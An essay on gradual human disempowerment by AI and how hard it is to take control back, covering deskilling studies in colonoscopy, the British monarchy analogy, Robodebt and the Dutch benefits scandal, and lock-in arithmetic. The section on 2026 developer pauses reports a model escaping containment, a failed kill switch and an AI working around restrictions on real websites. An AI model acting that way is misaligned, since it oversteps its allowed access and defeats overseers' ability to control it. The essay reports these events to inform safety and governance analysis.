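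AI companies compete hard, and they have begun to estimate the cost of safety measures. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If it covered a quarter of a company's computing, the total computing bill would rise by 5 per cent, which a rich company can afford for a while. But the AI would still be doing the work, and paying people to take it over again would probably cost far more.

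### Skills that fade

Some of the best measurements of what happens to a skill when AI takes over part of it come from colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

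*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

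The researchers suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when they had to work without AI. But they didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they ever used it. Either AI made them less attentive even while they were using it, or something else about those months, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered the rate. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

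A larger study in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

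| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' rise from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

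Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI caused the Polish decline, it may be a habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian test is more relevant to taking control back, because it measures how well people work after they stop.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one Japanese hospital where doctors worked both with and without AI. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that 31 invasive cancers were detected in the group examined without AI, compared with 16 in a group of equal size examined with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers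 respond in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that these cancers were large, about 2 centimetres across on average, so the groups probably differed in some way that nobody had measured.

The evidence that AI erodes medical skill is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. But all these studies tested people who had learned to work without AI. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Nobody has yet tested a profession whose members have never worked without AI, though a country might have such professions after forty years of drift. If AI is one reason employers hire fewer beginners, skills could disappear as experienced workers retire, even if no individual forgets anything.

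### Systems too complex to run by hand

Even skilled people may be unable to run a system that AI has rebuilt around its own abilities. Suppose 200 officials in a benefits office used to decide ten claims a day each, using rules that fitted in a handbook. AI now adjusts each claimant's payment every day, making 200,000 decisions daily. At the old pace, the office would need 20,000 officials to replace the AI, and they might not understand the new rules without help from other AI.

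But the office could bring back the handbook and set payments once a year instead of copying what the machine does. People would regain control but lose the benefits of the finer adjustments, and some claimants would be worse off. For a single office, then, complexity mostly increases what people lose by taking control back. Taking it back is harder if banks, landlords and tax offices have built their own systems around daily payments, because the office can't simplify its rules without disrupting those systems.

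### Kings who kept their titles

People can also keep a legal power that they no longer have any practical way to use. In his exchange with Davidson, Kulveit compared this to the British monarchy. The king once had a large say in taxes and could spend the money. British taxpayers still pay His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has little say in how the money is raised or spent. Kulveit thinks AI systems might likewise collect income in the name of humans who have very little say in how it is used.

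Someone objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly or without noticing. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649. His son regained the throne in 1660 but had to accept more restrictions. James II then defied Parliament and lost his throne. George III's American colonies rebelled over taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. According to this reply, British kings then gave up their remaining powers because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, after which the others surrendered peacefully.

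The objection is right about how the loss began, but Kulveit's comparison fits the later stages better. In 1834 William IV replaced the prime minister, Lord Melbourne, with Robert Peel. Peel could not win a majority in the House of Commons, and Melbourne was back within five months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. Nobody had to rebel or abolish the king's legal power to appoint ministers, because he could no longer use it to choose who governed.

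The history of the monarchy is good evidence that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but weak evidence that people would fail to notice the loss, since Charles I noticed and was still defeated. Kings also had opponents who wanted their power and organised to take it. If AI gained influence gradually and without anyone planning it, there might be no such opponent to resist and no open conflict to alert people to the change.

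### Automated decisions that people reversed

In Australia and the Netherlands, people exposed harmful automated decisions and eventually got governments to reverse them. Both reversals took years.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The averaging made it look as though they had earned A$500 every fortnight, even while they were out of work. The government then demanded repayment unless they could disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

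In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had doubted that this was legal. The scheme grew rapidly in 2016, and by early 2017 recipients were sharing their stories online and in newspapers. That March, a tribunal member ruled that such debts had no legal basis, but the government neither appealed nor stopped. It conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million, covering about 470,000 debts. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

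In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, the law and the tax authority's strict reading of it caused much of the harm. Parents who made a small mistake could be forced to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, was among the first to see a pattern. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept investigating. The highest administrative court upheld the full repayments until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, after some families had already lost their homes.

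Each scandal came to light because the people it harmed knew something was wrong. An Australian with old payslips could show that a debt was false. Both countries also still had lawyers, journalists and officials who could examine claims without the system. Neither reversal ended automation in government, or was meant to. The cases suggest that a country can correct a bad system that has been running for a few years, but they don't show that it could do without automated decisions after dismissing everyone who used to make those decisions by hand.

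### Developers that pulled back in 2026

AI companies reversed course much faster in 2026, though on a smaller scale. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed. By November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

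In October, Anthropic's "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, often by working around a restriction. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its "Improving our alignment and security efforts" describes an earlier safeguard, a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

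Competition doesn't prevent every pause. OpenAI stopped work twice in two months even though a major rival had seen no need to slow down. But the models in the September pause were still in development, so no hospital or tax office had to find another way to work while they were off.

### What a majority can switch off now

People may have less control to lose than the theory of gradual disempowerment suggests. In an online discussion of the theory, one critic imagined that most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre and stop running a particular model. They could not reliably force it to, because laws and procedures protect the company. Even a much larger majority might fail, and it couldn't act quickly. The critic added that companies already ignore laws and that a few people already hold much of the power, mostly for reasons that have little to do with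 AI.

Others replied that a large majority could usually get what it wanted on an issue it cared about by electing legislators who would pass a law. If it failed, that would often be because other people had more power, which isn't the same as humanity losing power.

The critic is right that one failure to turn off a data centre would prove very little. Researchers would have to compare how long it takes people to stop a system now with how long it took twenty years earlier. People can also exercise control without a majority. Robodebt's legal defeat needed one claimant with a good case and a court that the government obeyed.

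A stricter test would be whether a system's owner, its users and the government could stop it if they all wanted to. If they couldn't, because they could not manage without it or because it resisted, disagreement among people would not explain the failure. The test would therefore avoid confusing the power of AI with the power of its owners.

### When a loss becomes permanent

One failed attempt to regain control doesn't establish lock-in. Charles II failed to take the English throne by force in 1651 but was restored in 1660. Nobody yet knows the thresholds beyond which human influence can't recover, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. One sign of lock-in would be that each attempt to work without AI took longer than the last. A worse sign would be that people needed an AI system's cooperation to begin such an attempt.

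Lock-in could arrive with little warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an office has 1,000 officials who can do its work without AI, a tenth of them leave every year, and nobody replaces them. Suppose also that each official could train two recruits a year, who could then train others. If the office decided to rebuild, the number of skilled officials would triple every year.

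| Years without new staff | Skilled officials left | Years needed to rebuild to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 122 | 2 |
| 40 | 15 | 4 |
| After the last one leaves | 0 | No one left to train recruits |

Real training would be slower, but the pattern would be similar. The office can lose nearly all its skilled staff and still recover within a few years, as long as a few remain. Once they leave, it would have to relearn the work from old manuals or from the AI it was trying to replace. Keeping even fifteen people in practice could therefore make a great difference to its ability to recover.

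### Matching safeguards to obstacles

Most proposed safeguards help with only one or two of the obstacles:

| Obstacle | Possible safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals that keep delegating** | International limits on delegation; taxes on AI revenue that pay for human work | Countries and firms gain by cheating |
| **Skills that fade** | Regular work without AI; a reserve of people who can teach | It costs money every year and may never seem necessary |
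| **Systems too complex to run by hand** | A rule that people must be able to understand AI's output | It may exclude the methods that work best |
| **Authority in name only** | People who must approve critical decisions and have the time and information to refuse | They may approve everything anyway |

Kulveit and colleagues propose versions of most of these, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mainly stopgaps. The more a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by getting around it. For example, a law might require a person to approve every loan, and a bank could comply by having one employee approve 3,000 a day, which leaves less than ten seconds for each loan in an eight-hour day.

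Another proposal is to give people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep up with faster, more complex institutions. A delegate would help citizens who couldn't follow a new law by themselves. But those citizens would then rely on the delegate and need some way to tell whether it was still working for them.

Governments could test several safeguards together by having an office work without AI for one week a year. The week would give staff practice, reveal which rules nobody understood, and show whether managers could still make decisions that other institutions would carry out. It would do little about competition, and it would be too dangerous in an air-defence centre. A benefits office could try it more safely if it kept the AI on standby to make urgent payments.
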